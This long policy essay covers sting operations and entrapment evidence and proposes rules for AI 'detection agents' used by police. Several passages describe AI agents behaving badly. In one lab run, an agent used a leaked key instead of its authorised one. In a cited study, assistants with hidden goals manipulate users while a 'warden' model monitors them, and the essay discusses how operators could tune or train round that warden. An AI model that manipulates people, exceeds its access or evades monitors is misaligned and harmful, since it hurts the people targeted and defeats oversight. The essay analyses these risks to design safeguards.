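To find out whether a sting reduces crime, researchers need a measure of crime that does not come from the sting itself. In an early evaluation, *Do Stings Control Crime?* (1989), Robert Langworthy studied a fencing sting in Birmingham, Alabama, in which police opened a shop and bought stolen goods from whoever brought them in. He found no sign that the sting had reduced crime, and car thefts appeared to rise while the police were buying.

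We would expect a rise in car theft if a new buyer with ready cash gives thieves a reason to steal more. The police could truthfully report dozens of arrests and many recovered cars while more people were having their cars stolen. This was one operation in one city, and car theft goes up and down for many reasons. But the same mechanism would apply to an agent that advertises to buy customer records. A clerk who steals records to sell to it has copied private data, even if the only buyer is the police.

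Checks on underage sales are much better evidence for stings. A young person working with the authorities tries to buy alcohol, and the seller faces a penalty if the sale goes through. Alexander Wagenaar, Traci Toomey and Darin Erickson studied these checks in cities in the American Midwest for *Preventing Youth Access to Alcohol* (2005). They measured the effect separately by sending their own young-looking buyers. Immediately after a check, the likelihood of a sale fell by 17%. In shops the effect disappeared within three months, while in bars and restaurants it shrank to about 8%, so authorities have to keep repeating the checks.

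Several things make a sale to a test buyer more informative than the clerk's sale to an agent. Real teenagers ask for beer every week, so a shop that sells to the tester would very probably have sold to someone else within days. In McAdams's terms, p is high. The tester asks once, at the normal price, as any teenager would. Illegal sales are also common in many places, which keeps the first bracket of the formula small. If 40 shops in 100 habitually sell to minors and 80% of those sell to the tester, the check catches 32 of them. If 5% of the other 60 also slip up, it catches three more, and 9% of the cases are manufactured. (These figures are invented.)

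The authorities also record refusals, so they can calculate what share of those tested were caught. If 35 of 100 shops sold alcohol to a tester last year and 20 of 100 did this year, the town has evidence that fewer shops are willing to make such a sale, provided that the testers looked about the same age and asked in the same way. The comparison would be meaningless if the tester were an AI agent that pushed harder each year because its operator kept improving it.

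### Terrorism stings

Terrorist attacks are too rare for a change in their number to reveal much about whether a sting worked, so researchers have instead examined how stings are conducted. Jesse Norris and Hanna Grol-Prokopczyk, in *Estimating the Prevalence of Entrapment in Post-9/11 Terrorism Cases* (2015), checked American prosecutions for twenty possible signs of entrapment, such as whether the informant proposed the crime or pressed a reluctant target. Many of the signs were common in cases that involved an informant or undercover officer.

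Such a score is useful for comparing operations, but it does not measure the manufactured share. Most of the signs describe what the agents did, so they are better evidence of how easily an unready person would have said yes than of how many targets were ready. If a man who was already planning an attack met a pushy informant, his case would score highly although the informant manufactured nothing. Adding up the signs also gives a free meal the same weight as an offer of $250,000, unless the researchers correct for it.

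Norris (2019) found that strong entrapment claims became more frequent after Islamist terrorists carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001, but not after an American opposed to the federal government carried out the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995. If the number of plots uncovered depended only on how many people were plotting, there would be no obvious reason for entrapment claims to increase after one attack and not the other. It seems more likely that the numbers partly reflect where the authorities chose to send informants.

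Norris regards the entrapment claims in many of the cases after 2001 as compelling, but the defence contributed to only a few acquittals. Field (2016) defends the courts in *Ethics and entrapment*, arguing that key pieces of evidence persuaded them that the targets were predisposed towards terrorism, so critics are wrong to say that the stings caught innocent people. Field may well be right about many individual defendants. But predisposition is a legal finding, and in *Cromitie* a rather general wish to do harm was enough to establish it. Nobody can estimate from such findings how many attacks would have happened without the stings.

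Comparison with other countries gives another reason to distrust the conviction rate. In *Another Form of American Exceptionalism?*, Norris (2021) identified 51 terrorism sting cases in 21 other countries, compared with 156 in the United States. Several countries had about the same average number of entrapment signs per case as the United States, and some of their cases raised entrapment claims as strong as those in the most criticised American stings. Yet foreign courts, unlike American ones, acquitted defendants because of entrapment in a high proportion of cases.

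If similar operations lead to convictions in one country and acquittals in another, convictions are a poor measure of whether investigators are finding real terrorists. Norris attributes the difference to politics, culture and law. Some of it could also come from the search for cases, since a foreign case that collapses over entrapment attracts publicity, which makes it easier to find than a routine conviction. The gap between 156 and 51 is also hard to interpret because it is not adjusted for how many people each country investigated.

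American prosecutors also use a defendant's earlier social media posts to prove predisposition, even when an informant developed and led the plot, according to Aziz (2023), who compiled a database of 646 federal terrorism-related cases against Muslims between 2001 and 2021. The sting at least did not induce these posts, but Aziz objects that prosecutors are using offensive speech, which the American constitution generally protects, as proof of willingness to commit a crime.

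The formula shows why that objection matters even to someone who has no sympathy for the speaker. Suppose that 10,000 people have posted in support of political violence, and ten of them would ever act. An agent that contacted all of them would talk to 999 people who would never act for each one who would. If it used the persuasive conversation from the first example, it would manufacture about 33 cases for each real one. Each defendant in the manufactured cases would have posted in support of violence before the agent made contact, and a jury would see that post but not the thousands of similar posts by people who did nothing.

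### Whom did the agents choose?

The fictitious robbery for which Mayfield was convicted followed a standard script. An undercover agent from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) posed as a drug courier with a grudge and invited the target to rob a house where he said his employers kept cocaine. The house and the drugs did not exist. Between 2006 and 2013, these stings led to charges against 94 people in 24 cases in the Chicago area. Nearly four-fifths of the defendants were black, and some asked the federal court to dismiss the charges, arguing that the ATF had picked them by race.

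To prove it, they had to show that the ATF could have chosen similar people of other races. Fagan (2016) prepared the statistics for the defence in *Report of Jeffrey Fagan, Ph.D*. Using state police records, he identified 292,442 people in eight counties with a conviction since 2000 for a violent, drug or firearms offence. He calculated that the chance of drawing 94 people with the defendants' racial mix from this group was less than 0.1%. From 2011 to 2013, only one of the 57 people recruited was white.

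Fagan also found that many defendants did not meet the ATF's own criteria for violent crime. This is a more direct sign of poor targeting than the racial figures, but it is not conclusive, because the agency's rules also let agents rely on a person's criminal reputation or on what he said about himself. The reputation can come from an informant, and a man may describe himself as a criminal to impress a drug courier.

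The government's expert, Max Schanzenbach, objected to both halves of the comparison. He argued that the ATF had chosen only the first target in each case, and that those men had recruited most of the others. In one case an informant mentioned a robbery to a man called Jones, who brought in two acquaintances, who brought in two more. If one choice by the ATF led to five arrests, counting it as five choices exaggerates the evidence of bias. Fagan accepted that the 24 cases alone would be too few for a stable result.

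Schanzenbach also thought it absurd to treat all 292,442 people as potential robbers of an armed drug gang. The same records contained 8,254 arrests for armed robbery and just 541 for invading a home with a firearm. The racial mix of the people arrested or convicted for such crimes was close to that of the defendants:

| Group | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants in the 24 cases | 79% | 10% |
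| All adults in the district | 18% | 11% |
| People arrested for home invasion with a firearm | 75% | 12% |
| People convicted of armed robbery | 72% | 16% |

In 2018 the judge in two of the cases refused to dismiss the charges. He thought that Fagan's comparison group was too broad and that Fagan's assumption of separate choices was unsound, but he found the racial figures deeply troubling and said that the stings should end. His criticisms of the statistics are reasonable. But arrest records partly reflect where the police patrol, and the judge noted that Schanzenbach's comparison did not prove that there was no discrimination.

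The experts were arguing about race, but any assessment of the stings would also need to know how many people in the area might have been willing to rob a drug house. They could not agree on that number, which could have been anywhere from a few hundred to almost 300,000. Neither expert's comparison included people who had heard about the robbery from an informant and turned it down. Without knowing how many refused, we cannot tell whether the informants made 94 arrests possible by choosing their targets well or by asking a large part of the neighbourhood.

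Some of the arrests look like good police work. Jones had sold an informant more than 20 guns, and the informant said Jones brought up robbery first. The men he assembled talked about earlier home invasions and arrived with two loaded pistols, a sawn-off shotgun, masks and zip ties. The agent had said he wanted professionals, so the talk might have been boasting, as Cromitie's was, but the weapons are harder to dismiss. In a different case, Conley had attended one meeting where others discussed the plan. An appeals court described the evidence against him as meagre but upheld his conviction. He could not claim entrapment because his fellow conspirators, not the government, had recruited him.

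Jones and Conley each add one to the number of people caught. Recruitment also complicates the calculation, because the formula treats every contact as separate. The Chicago cases averaged almost four defendants each. If an agent turns one person into an offender and asks him to bring friends, the total includes the friends too, although the agent may never have spoken to them before the day of the arrest.

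Measures of how serious the crimes were have the same weakness as the total. The undercover agent decided how much imaginary cocaine was in the house, and the amount could determine the sentence. In one case elsewhere in the country, the amount triggered a minimum of 20 years. When an agency reports the kilograms its targets conspired to steal, or the years in prison they received, those figures partly reflect the amounts its own agents chose.

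### Bait that caught the wrong agent

Computer security has a simpler kind of sting. A defender leaves a fake password where an intruder might find it, and an alarm goes off if anyone uses it. No one persuades the intruder to do anything. The defender assumes that legitimate users never use the fake password, so f is zero in the formula. If that is true, every alarm is a real intrusion, however rare intruders are.

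The assumption may fail when some of the legitimate users are AI agents. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) describes a test in which a group of AI agents attacked a mock database while a legitimate AI agent used the same system. In one run in November 2026, the legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it opened a page that appeared to have leaked another key and used that one instead. The system cut it off as an intruder. By the end of the run, the system had also cut off four of the five attackers, so one in five of its catches was wrong.

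This was a single run of a small model in a laboratory. In another run with a different model, the legitimate agent saw the bait and left it alone. But even a low error rate would cause trouble in ordinary use, where most visitors are legitimate. Suppose 99 legitimate agents use a system for every attacker, and 95% of attackers and 1% of legitimate agents take the bait. About half of the alarms would then come from legitimate agents.

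Ghifiardi recommends treating use of the bait as a strong signal but not as proof, and responding in ways that are easy to reverse, such as the experiment's 15-minute exclusion, after which a software agent can try again. The consequences for a clerk reported to the police on the same kind of evidence are harder to undo.

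## Rules for designing a detection agent

Young people who test shops for underage sales follow written instructions, and many of those instructions would suit a detection agent. Under the Scottish Government's *A Practical Guide to Test Purchasing in Scotland*, officers tell the volunteer as exactly as possible what to say. The volunteer gives their true age if the seller asks. If the seller refuses the sale, the volunteer must not try to persuade them and should leave the shop. Officers turn away any volunteer who seems over-eager to obtain a sale.

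The Better Regulation Delivery Office's *Age Restricted Products and Services* (2014), a British government code for England and Wales, has similar rules and adds that a volunteer's pay must not depend on the outcome. Councils need enough intelligence about each shop to avoid "fishing trips", and they should tell the business the result in writing, even if it passed. In the United States, the FDA, which regulates tobacco, generally sends a warning letter the first time a shop fails a check, so one mistake by a shop assistant has limited consequences.

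California officers can use underage decoys to catch sellers who supply alcohol to minors. *Minor Decoy Law Part 2* (2026), from the ABC Appeals Board, the state body that hears appeals over alcohol licences, lists five minimum safeguards. The decoy must be under 20, look under 21, carry their own identification or none, and answer questions about their age truthfully. After a sale, officers must try to have the decoy identify the seller face to face. Under the *California Code of Regulations* (1996), a seller can use any breach of these rules as a defence.

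Even an enforceable rule can leave a gap. In a 2017 case that Justia summarises, a shop worker made a mistaken remark about a decoy's age and the decoy stayed silent. CVS, the pharmacy chain, argued that the silence was misleading. The California Court of Appeal held that decoys only have to answer questions truthfully, and the worker had made a statement. If the clerk writes "These records are public anyway", a detection agent that has to be truthful only when asked could exploit the same gap by leaving the mistake uncorrected.

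A shop test consists of one request, so its rules give little guidance on long conversations. The US Department of Justice's guidelines for FBI undercover operations go further. Before agents may offer anyone an inducement to commit a crime, the approving official must be satisfied that the target will understand that the activity is illegal, that the inducement is justifiable for that type of crime, and that the offer is likely to reveal crime. The FBI also needs either a reasonable indication that the target is involved in similar crime, or an opportunity designed to attract only people predisposed to it. When the department announced the first such guidelines, it described them as significantly more restrictive than entrapment law.

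The eight rules below adapt these precedents to software. Rules, or parts of rules, marked "inferred" are based on reasoning from court cases and experiments rather than on existing guidance.

| Rule | What a reviewer can check | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never proposes the offence first | Who first mentions or hints at it | Police guidance on online stings |
| A clear refusal ends the contact | Any message after a refusal, from any persona | Underage-sales protocols |
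| The number and length of contacts are limited | People contacted, and messages and days for each | FBI time limits; the limit per person is inferred |
| Rewards stay at the going rate | The price, against records of real deals | FBI guidelines and case law |
| No appeals to love, pity or need | The reasons the agent gives for agreeing | Case law |
| The agent offers a way out before the decisive step | A plain warning and an exit that costs nothing | Inferred |
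| Nobody rewards the model for reports | Training data, instructions and contracts | Underage-sales protocols; applying it to models is inferred |
| A second system can stop the conversation | A log of what it read and blocked | Inferred |

### Who raises the crime

American task forces on internet crimes against children tell undercover officers to let the target "set the tone, pace, and subject matter", according to a television report on a Florida sting, copied by the campaign group ACSOL as *FL* (2014). A detection agent can follow this rule by not mentioning the offence until the other person does. The rule would have stopped the Sweetie researchers from inventing a younger sister. It is stricter than California law, under which who proposed the crime does not matter, according to *Chapter 55* by the Alameda County District Attorney's Office.

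Version A of the clerk's story passes if answering the advertisement counts as raising the subject. Version B fails because the agent asks for the records. An agent that follows the rule therefore won't catch a clerk who would sell records if asked but never looks for a buyer.

The number of such offenders would depend on the offence. In a Georgia sting where investigators posed as children, suspects made contact and steered the conversation towards sex in more than 400 of over 600 exchanges, according to the Florida Action Committee's *Defendant WINS in Federal Internet Sting Prosecution*. The rule would not have affected those exchanges, and nobody knows how many people in the others were dangerous. Far fewer data thieves or corrupt officials would make an offer to a stranger. An exception for Version B seems reasonable when investigators have evidence against the particular clerk, such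 as copied files, because the agent is then unlikely to be giving the clerk a new idea.

An operator could get round the rule with hints, as the agents behind "Sharon" did. A search for explicit words could miss these hints. A better check is to show a reviewer only the messages the agent sent before the suspect named the offence, and ask what the offence is. If the reviewer can guess, the agent raised it. This works less well when the persona is a child, since her age alone suggests what the investigators are looking for.

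### When to stop

Goldman's *Craigslist Sex Sting Prosecution Rejected as "Outrageous Misconduct"* describes a sting that would have ended quickly if the detective had accepted a refusal. In 2014 a detective in Washington State posted an advertisement in an adults-only section of the classified advertising site Craigslist. A man named Solomon replied, and she later told him that she was almost 15. He wrote that he was "not willing to get into trouble" (Grabosky and Urbas, 2019, *Online Undercover Investigations and the Role of Private Third Parties*). He tried to end the conversation seven times, and each time she continued to solicit him. She sent most of the more than 200 messages, some sexually explicit. The trial judge dismissed the charges, and an appeal court upheld the decision in 2018.

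Judges do not often go that far. In 2023 the Washington State Court of Appeals upheld a conviction from another online sting after the trial judge had applied the state's five-part test for outrageous conduct. An agency that wants its AI agent to stop when someone refuses should build that rule into the software, because a court may never require it.

Stopping also removes the advantage of asking repeatedly. In the invented example of 20 approaches, it would cut the agent's success rate from 64% to 5%. The drawback is that experienced criminals often turn strangers away out of caution. Solomon's message also said he suspected a police trap, so a refusal can show fear of arrest as well as unwillingness. The agent could still answer if the person later returned voluntarily.

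The ban on asking again after a refusal has to apply to the person, not the account, because an operator can otherwise send a second persona to someone who refused the first. The agent could also evade the ban by not counting a vague answer as a refusal. If the person replies "Not sure what you mean", it is fair for the agent to clarify once, in plain terms, but it should count a second evasive answer as a no.

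A limit on the length of contact is still necessary for people who never quite refuse. An FBI operation approved by headquarters may run for up to six months without new authorisation. But that limit applies to the operation, not to contact with each person, and six months was enough for Sharon to change what Poehlman wrote about. The British code on test purchases comes closer to a limit per person. It quotes official guidance that a young person who makes a single purchase is unlikely to count as a covert human source, but that this changes if they return to the shop in a way that encourages familiarity.

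Investigators could base the limit on how long real deals take. The sellers LURE contacted on Telegram usually needed only three rounds of messages, so a three-week conversation with such a seller would need special justification. A word cap is also sensible, because an agent allowed few messages could make each one longer. Slowing the agent to human speed is no substitute, since researchers have tested only how that restriction affects opinions. Short limits would make the agent useless in criminal groups that take months to trust a newcomer. Agencies could also evade them by dividing one operation into several or having an officer take over when the agent reaches its limit.

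A separate cap on the number of people the agent contacts limits the total harm if the other rules fail. The operator should name the people or the narrowly defined place in advance, as British councils do with shops, so that the agent cannot keep contacting new people until somebody says yes.

### What the agent may offer

The going-rate rule would allow Version B and exclude Version D. It would miss few offenders, because someone who already sells records normally accepts the market price, although a few may hold out for more. Software can easily enforce the rule by comparing each offer with prices from earlier cases. But those prices must come from deals between real criminals. If an agency uses what it paid in its own stings, a generous offer in one case will raise the limit for later ones.

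Money is also easier to limit than other inducements. An agent could keep to the usual price but also promise the clerk a job, or assure the clerk that nobody will find out. The Alameda County prosecutors list such assurances as improper inducements, alongside promises of a large payoff. The rule also gives less protection to a clerk in debt, who may find even the usual price hard to refuse.

Appeals to love, pity or need give people reasons to agree to a crime other than wanting to commit it. The ban on such appeals would have stopped Kalchinian from pleading withdrawal and Potts from talking about Mayfield's family. It has greater drawbacks than the limit on money, because an agent that must stay cool and businesslike will seem odd in places where people make friends before they do business. The agent may also miss offenders who look for affection and exploitation together.

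The agent could comply with the ban and still have the same effect. Sharon never asked Poehlman to act out of love for her, but he knew he would lose her attention if he refused. A filter that looks for pleas will not catch a pleasant agent that keeps returning to one subject, so the rule also needs the limit on length.

### A way out

Before the clerk sends the file, the agent could write, "This is private customer data, and selling it is a crime. If you'd rather not, that's fine." A clerk who sells after that has made a clearer choice. Existing rules support giving this warning. The FBI requires illegality to be reasonably clear to the target, and the Model Penal Code treats tricking someone into thinking the conduct is legal as entrapment. If the clerk says something mistaken, like "These records are public anyway," the agent should also correct it without being asked.

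Such a warning can lead some people to withdraw while others continue, as the girl's stated age seems to have done in *Ramelson*. But a real buyer of stolen data would rarely discuss the law, so the warning may reveal the agent to experienced sellers. Other sellers may withdraw that day and sell to someone else later. The agency has to accept losing both kinds of seller, because it cannot tell a cautious thief from an innocent person who was relieved to withdraw.

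A person who takes the exit must lose nothing except the deal, which was not true of the exit Sharon offered. An agent could also offer the exit before there is anything to leave, or repeat it mechanically to make the transcript look better to a jury. Reviewers can check for these problems by counting how many people accept the exit. If almost nobody does across hundreds of conversations with ordinary employees, the exit probably isn't real.

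### What counts as success

The British code considers young people unsuitable if they seem too keen to "catch out" a business. The equivalent for a language model is being trained or selected to obtain admissions of wrongdoing. Nobody should train the agent on transcripts that led to arrests, choose between versions by how many reports they produce, or pay a vendor for each case.

The operator can instead score the agent on how well it distinguishes clerks who already sell records from those who don't. Researchers would write simulated clerks of both kinds, reward the agent only for offers from existing sellers, and penalise it heavily for offers from anyone else. In the invented example of three possible messages, this scoring would favour the plain message over the most aggressive one. The agency would lose 30 in every 100 sellers but spare 29 in every 100 clerks who had never sold anything.

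Pressure to induce wrongdoing can return through a less obvious score. A vendor might reward a model for long conversations or fast replies from suspects, and the model could learn to flatter people to get them. A police department that renews a contract only if arrests rise is also rewarding reports, regardless of the software's instructions. Reviewers therefore need to see the contract as well as the code.

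### A second system that can stop the conversation

Most of these rules depend on someone noticing a breach during the conversation. Officers cannot read thousands of chats live, but another model could. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar arrangement on 120 people. Each made four decisions after talking to an AI assistant: whom to hire, which files a coding assistant could open, which business strategy to present and which fund to invest in. In two of the four, the assistant had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to hire the weaker candidate. For some participants, a second model, called a *warden*, read the conversation and privately warned them of possible manipulation.

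The warden reduced how often people made the choice the assistant steered them toward, from 65.4% of cases to 30.4%. The reduction was clear in the file, strategy and investment tasks, but smaller and not statistically significant in the hiring task. The warden also made people more suspicious of honest assistants, whose success rate fell by 8.6 percentage points. In the hiring task, it too often misclassified ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering.

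The warden in this experiment was a weaker model than the assistant it watched. In simulations where other models played the users, the manipulative assistant succeeded 34.7% of the time with no warden, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as capable as itself. This suggests that effective supervision doesn't require an expensive model, although Wachowiak and colleagues found that any single simulated user poorly predicted how people behaved.

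In a sting, a private warning to the clerk would expose the agent, so the second system (the warden) would have to block the agent's message or end the contact. The experiment did not test this, because its warden could only advise the user. Blocking should protect people at least as well as advice they may ignore, but only when the warden recognises the problem. Its false alarms would also end some conversations with real offenders.

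The operator could defeat the system by buying the agent and the warden from the same vendor and adjusting the warden until it rarely objected. The agent might also learn to avoid whatever the warden blocks, if the vendor trains the two together. A separate organisation should choose the warden and occasionally insert known bad messages to check that the warden still stops them. The warden must also read the whole conversation, since "I thought of you today" is harmless in a first message but may be pressure after a refusal.

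### Would a law-abiding agent need these rules?

One alternative is to build an agent that obeys the law in general. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents in high-stakes roles, above all in government, should refuse to break important laws even when their operators order them to. Earlier proposals relied on programmers translating a few laws into code, whereas current models can read and reason about laws in ordinary language. The paper contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would be bad for their operator.

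The proposal would help with some abuses, such as an agent that threatens a suspect or hacks a phone. It would do less about entrapment, because most courts treat entrapment as a reason to stop or defeat a prosecution, not as an offence by the investigator. An agent could obey every criminal law and still spend three weeks talking the clerk into a sale. In an American federal court, the sale might lead to a sound conviction if the clerk had a criminal record. An agent that knew the case law well could apply as much pressure as judges tend to tolerate.

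In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure which laws an agent should follow, and they would let it take some legal risks. Their most useful suggestion for detection agents is that anyone who wants to use an agent in a high-stakes setting such as government should have to show beforehand that it follows the law. A police force could likewise have to show that its agent does not manufacture offences, which requires a way to measure whether it does.

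### Testing the agent on volunteers

An agency can make this measurement before it uses the agent on a suspect. The following design is inferred, though its safeguards could be modelled on those of the warden experiment. Adults agree to take part in a study of conversations with AI. Each receives a list of invented customer names, promises to keep it private and confirms that they intend to. The agent then plays a buyer and offers £2 for the list. Selling it breaks a promise but harms nobody, and the agency counts how many volunteers sell. A second group receives the £2 offer in a single message, to show how many would have sold without the conversation.

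If an agency tests its agent on n volunteers and none of them gives in, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. With one ready person in every 100 contacts, the agent could induce at most about one in 1,500 of the others if manufactured cases were to stay below a tenth of the total. To show that its agent stays below that rate, the agency would need to test about 4,500 volunteers, with none giving in. A suspicion requirement makes an agent much easier to test. If good evidence had raised the share of ready people to 30%, the agent could induce as many as one in 35 of the others, and 105 volunteers would be enough.

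Breaking a small promise is easier than committing a crime, so the test may exaggerate the danger. But volunteers are rarely as lonely or desperate as Poehlman, and they know they are in a study, so the test may also miss the people most at risk. It is more useful for comparing two versions of an agent than for predicting how many people either would lead into crime.

A study that works also raises an ethical problem, because it will persuade some people to do something they regret, and researchers can't explain everything in advance without spoiling the result. Wachowiak and colleagues obtained consent and an internal ethics review, explained the study afterwards, and let people withdraw their data. They also made some of their assistants honest, partly so that participants would not assume that every AI was manipulative. The volunteer test could copy all of these measures. Whether to include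 vulnerable people is a harder decision, because excluding them from the study would leave them unprotected in the real operation. A cautious compromise is to recruit them only for the plain offer and forbid the agent from having the full conversation with anyone similar in the real operation.

A vendor could pass the test with a gentle version and sell a pushier one, so the agency should test the version it will use and any update to it.

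### Comparing a plain offer with a conversation

Volunteers cannot show what the agent does to real suspects. For that, the agency can assign suspects at random to a plain offer or a full conversation, which is the same method researchers used to measure persuasion for petitions. Suppose it has grounds to suspect 200 people, and that searches afterwards look for evidence of offences before contact. These numbers are invented:

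| Group | Contacted | Accepted | Accepted, with evidence of earlier offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain offer | 100 | 12 | 9 |
| Full conversation | 100 | 27 | 11 |

People were assigned to the groups at random, so about 12 of the 27 who accepted in the conversation group would probably have accepted a plain offer too. The other 15, or 56%, are the estimated effect of the conversation. With groups this small, the true effect could be from about 4 to 26 people in 100.

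Some of the 15 may not be manufactured cases, because an experienced seller may ignore a brief offer from a stranger and need a conversation before trusting a buyer. The searches found evidence of earlier offences for two more people in the conversation group than in the plain-offer group, but the conversation group also had 13 more people without such evidence. Some of those 13 may have offended before without leaving a trace. Still, an agency that saw these figures would have little reason to continue with the conversation. The plain offer may also have created a few of the offences by the 12 people who accepted it, and this comparison can't rule that out.

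The objection to this test is much more serious than the one to using volunteers. Nobody in it has consented, and if the estimate is right, the agency has led about 15 people into a crime to learn whether its agent does so. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error would shrink to about three people in 100 either way, but the agent would induce about 150 additional offences.

One defence of the experiment is that the agency was going to use the full conversation with everyone anyway, so random assignment halves the number of people who face it. The agency could also stop as soon as a difference appeared. This defence fails if the agency extends the operation for the sake of the experiment. Even within the original operation, the agency should not prosecute anyone in the conversation group without evidence from outside the chat, because nobody can tell which of the 27 would have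 accepted the plain offer.

Choosing by lottery which suspects face more pressure also seems unfair, but the lottery at least gives them all the same chance, and an investigator's hunch would otherwise decide. A greater practical obstacle is that every defendant in the conversation group could cite the result in court, so an agency that expects a bad result has a good reason never to run the test.

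### Is an agent cleaner than an informant?

A police force that gives up its detection agent may go back to paid informants, who have a poor record. In *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Compliance with the Attorney General's Investigative Guidelines* (2005), the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found many failures to follow the rules on informants but comparatively few in undercover operations. The D.C. Circuit recounts in *United States v. Richard Kelly* (1983) that the FBI created Abscam, a sting against corrupt officials that began in 1978, with the help of a convicted confidence man. The court still reinstated the jury's verdict against Kelly. Defendants in the related case *United States v. Myers* (1981) complained about missing tapes, the use of middlemen and the informant's finances.

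An agent can avoid each of these problems. It can record every word, whereas Hussain's first conversation with Cromitie survives only in Hussain's account. It can follow instructions that a lawyer has approved, and it has no debts to pay or prison sentence to reduce. It cannot resent a suspect or invent a confession to keep its job. An agent that kept to the eight rules would be better for the suspect than an informant like Hussain and would provide better evidence.

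These advantages depend on how the agency sets the agent up. The log is complete only if it includes the agent's instructions, the exact version of the model, and records of the people who refused. Somebody must also read the log itself, not a summary. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) warns that a language model could add content to a witness statement and make a weak case look stronger, and a summary of three weeks of chat carries the same risk. A language model's instructions are fixed, but the words it produces are not. The agent has no personal stake, but its vendor and operator may both want arrests, and they decide what it learns from.

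The biggest difference between an agent and a human informant is the number of people put at risk. Hussain worked on Cromitie for eleven months, and the plot drew in four men. The persuasive agent in the invented example led 198 people into offences in one operation, and would have done so even while keeping perfect records. An informant also gets tired, needs money and eventually gives up on someone who keeps disappearing, as Cromitie did. An agent has none of these limits unless its operator adds them. Without caps on contacts, an agent could therefore do more harm than a dishonest informant, even if each of its conversations looked better in court.

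## Who answers for the agent, and how it is supervised

The federal agents who used Kalchinian against Sherman did not ask how he was persuading him. The US Supreme Court still held the government responsible for Kalchinian's methods, reasoning that it could not benefit from an informer's work and then plead ignorance of it. A police force should likewise answer for messages its software writes, even if no officer has read them.

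It is less clear who answers for the agent when a company, an employer or a group of volunteers runs it. Entrapment law mainly restrains the state, so in the United States and England, someone talked into a crime by a private person can rarely rely on it.

### Private stings

Predator Hunters is one of many British groups whose members pose as children online. In 2017 its leader joined a chat app as "Bexie". The app accepted only adults, so he registered her as 18, but her profile described her as 14. Someone using the phone of a man known as L invited her to have sex with him and his girlfriend. Bexie repeated her age and asked whether it bothered him. He arranged a meeting anyway, and police arrested L at his flat.

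The trial judge stayed the case because he thought the group had no reasonable grounds to suspect grooming on the app, and that private citizens who act as an internet police force should follow the same rules as the police. The Court of Appeal disagreed and ordered a new trial. Burnett (2018) explained in *R. v TL* that a stay for entrapment stops the state from exploiting its own abuse of power, and that no state agent had abused any power here. A court could still halt a case that depended on "sufficiently gross misconduct" by a private citizen, but no reported case had ended that way. In one earlier case, a journalist posing as a patient persuaded a doctor to sign her off sick so that she could go on holiday. A disciplinary panel halted the proceedings against the doctor, but the High Court overruled the panel.

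Burnett added that the police could properly have done what the group's leader did, because the leader gave Bexie's age at the first inquiry and never took the initiative. The decision therefore leaves open how an English court would treat a private agent that pressed someone for weeks. If the clerk's employer ran Version C, the clerk would have to show that three weeks of appeals to friendship amounted to gross misconduct. The clerk could more realistically argue that the messages are unfair evidence, or that they prove little about the clerk.

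The distinction between police and private citizens makes sense if the purpose of a stay is to discipline the state. But the trial judge's view becomes more attractive once volunteers have detection agents, because one person could then test as many people as a police force can, with no superior officer or code of conduct. The test in *TL* would not cover this, because it requires gross misconduct towards the defendant, and an agent could approach ten thousand people politely without committing any.

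In a Scottish case, a member of another group posed on a dating app as a 13-year-old boy, and a man called Sutherland sent the decoy a sexual image and arranged to meet. Sutherland argued that prosecutors' use of the messages violated his right to respect for his private life and correspondence. The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in *Sutherland v Her Majesty's Advocate* (2020). It held that such messages did not deserve protection, and that Sutherland could not reasonably expect a stranger he believed to be 13 to keep them secret.

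That reasoning gives less support to an agent run by the police. The UK Supreme Court relied partly on the absence of state surveillance, and accepted that Sutherland might reasonably have expected privacy from the police. Its first reason also covers only people who write something criminal, and most of the people an agent contacts may not. *Citizen Led Policing in the Digital Realm*, a commentary on the case, criticises the judges for making protection depend on a message's contents. This is a good objection, because an investigator has to read a message to learn whether it deserved protection.

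Private stings are also common in the United States. Dozens of civilian groups pose as children, arrange meetings with adults and livestream what follows, according to *As ‘child predator hunters’ go viral, states grapple with the risks* (Watford, 2026), a Stateline report that The Daily Chronicle carried in November 2026. It notes that some officials fear these tactics could jeopardise criminal investigations. The tactics also endanger bystanders, suspects and the hunters, according to the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Vigilante Actions Can Hurt Ongoing Investigations, Endanger Safety*. The targets are often vulnerable, according to The Watonga Republican's *Predator Hunters’ Tactics Concern Police, Advocates*, which describes an Oklahoma man who confronted an autistic man with confetti and cameras in a pizza restaurant.

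These groups do not appear to use AI agents yet, but nothing about their work requires a human to write the messages.

### When private work becomes police work

A private operation can become the state's if the police direct it. In Maryland, *Official Statement from Sheriff Gahler* announced the end of a third covert operation "in partnership with Chris Hansen", a television presenter known for filming such stings. The sheriff's office took part, so a defendant could raise entrapment in the usual way.

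A police department that buys Overwatch and chooses its targets is in the same position, whoever wrote the software. The case is harder when a vendor runs agents at its own expense and offers police the finished files. In *TL* the defence argued that the group's leader was a covert police source, but the trial judge found no evidence that the group was acting for the police. Officers had told the leader, though only after the events, that they did not condone the group's activities.

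If a police force regularly buys files from a vendor, and the vendor knows which kind it prefers, the force is directing the work even if it never issues an instruction. Courts should treat the vendor as the force's agent, because otherwise the police could avoid entrapment law by outsourcing the conversation. This reasoning doesn't apply to a single unsolicited tip, because the police had no chance to influence how anyone obtained it.

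An employer's agent rarely becomes a police agent, because the employer usually investigates first and calls the police later. If officers ask the employer to continue the agent's conversation with an employee so that the employee says more, the messages sent after that request are part of the police investigation.

### Does inducement need someone who intended it?

An operator may reply that nobody meant to induce wrongdoing, since the instructions were to find out whether the clerk sells records and the model added the pleas itself.

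This reply fails under most legal tests. The Seventh Circuit and the Model Penal Code both look at the investigators' methods and the risk those methods created. The only purpose the Code requires is obtaining evidence, and the people who deployed the agent had that purpose. An accidental push might not count as entrapment under Hill, McLeod and Tanyi's definition, which depends partly on intentions, but the offence would still be manufactured.

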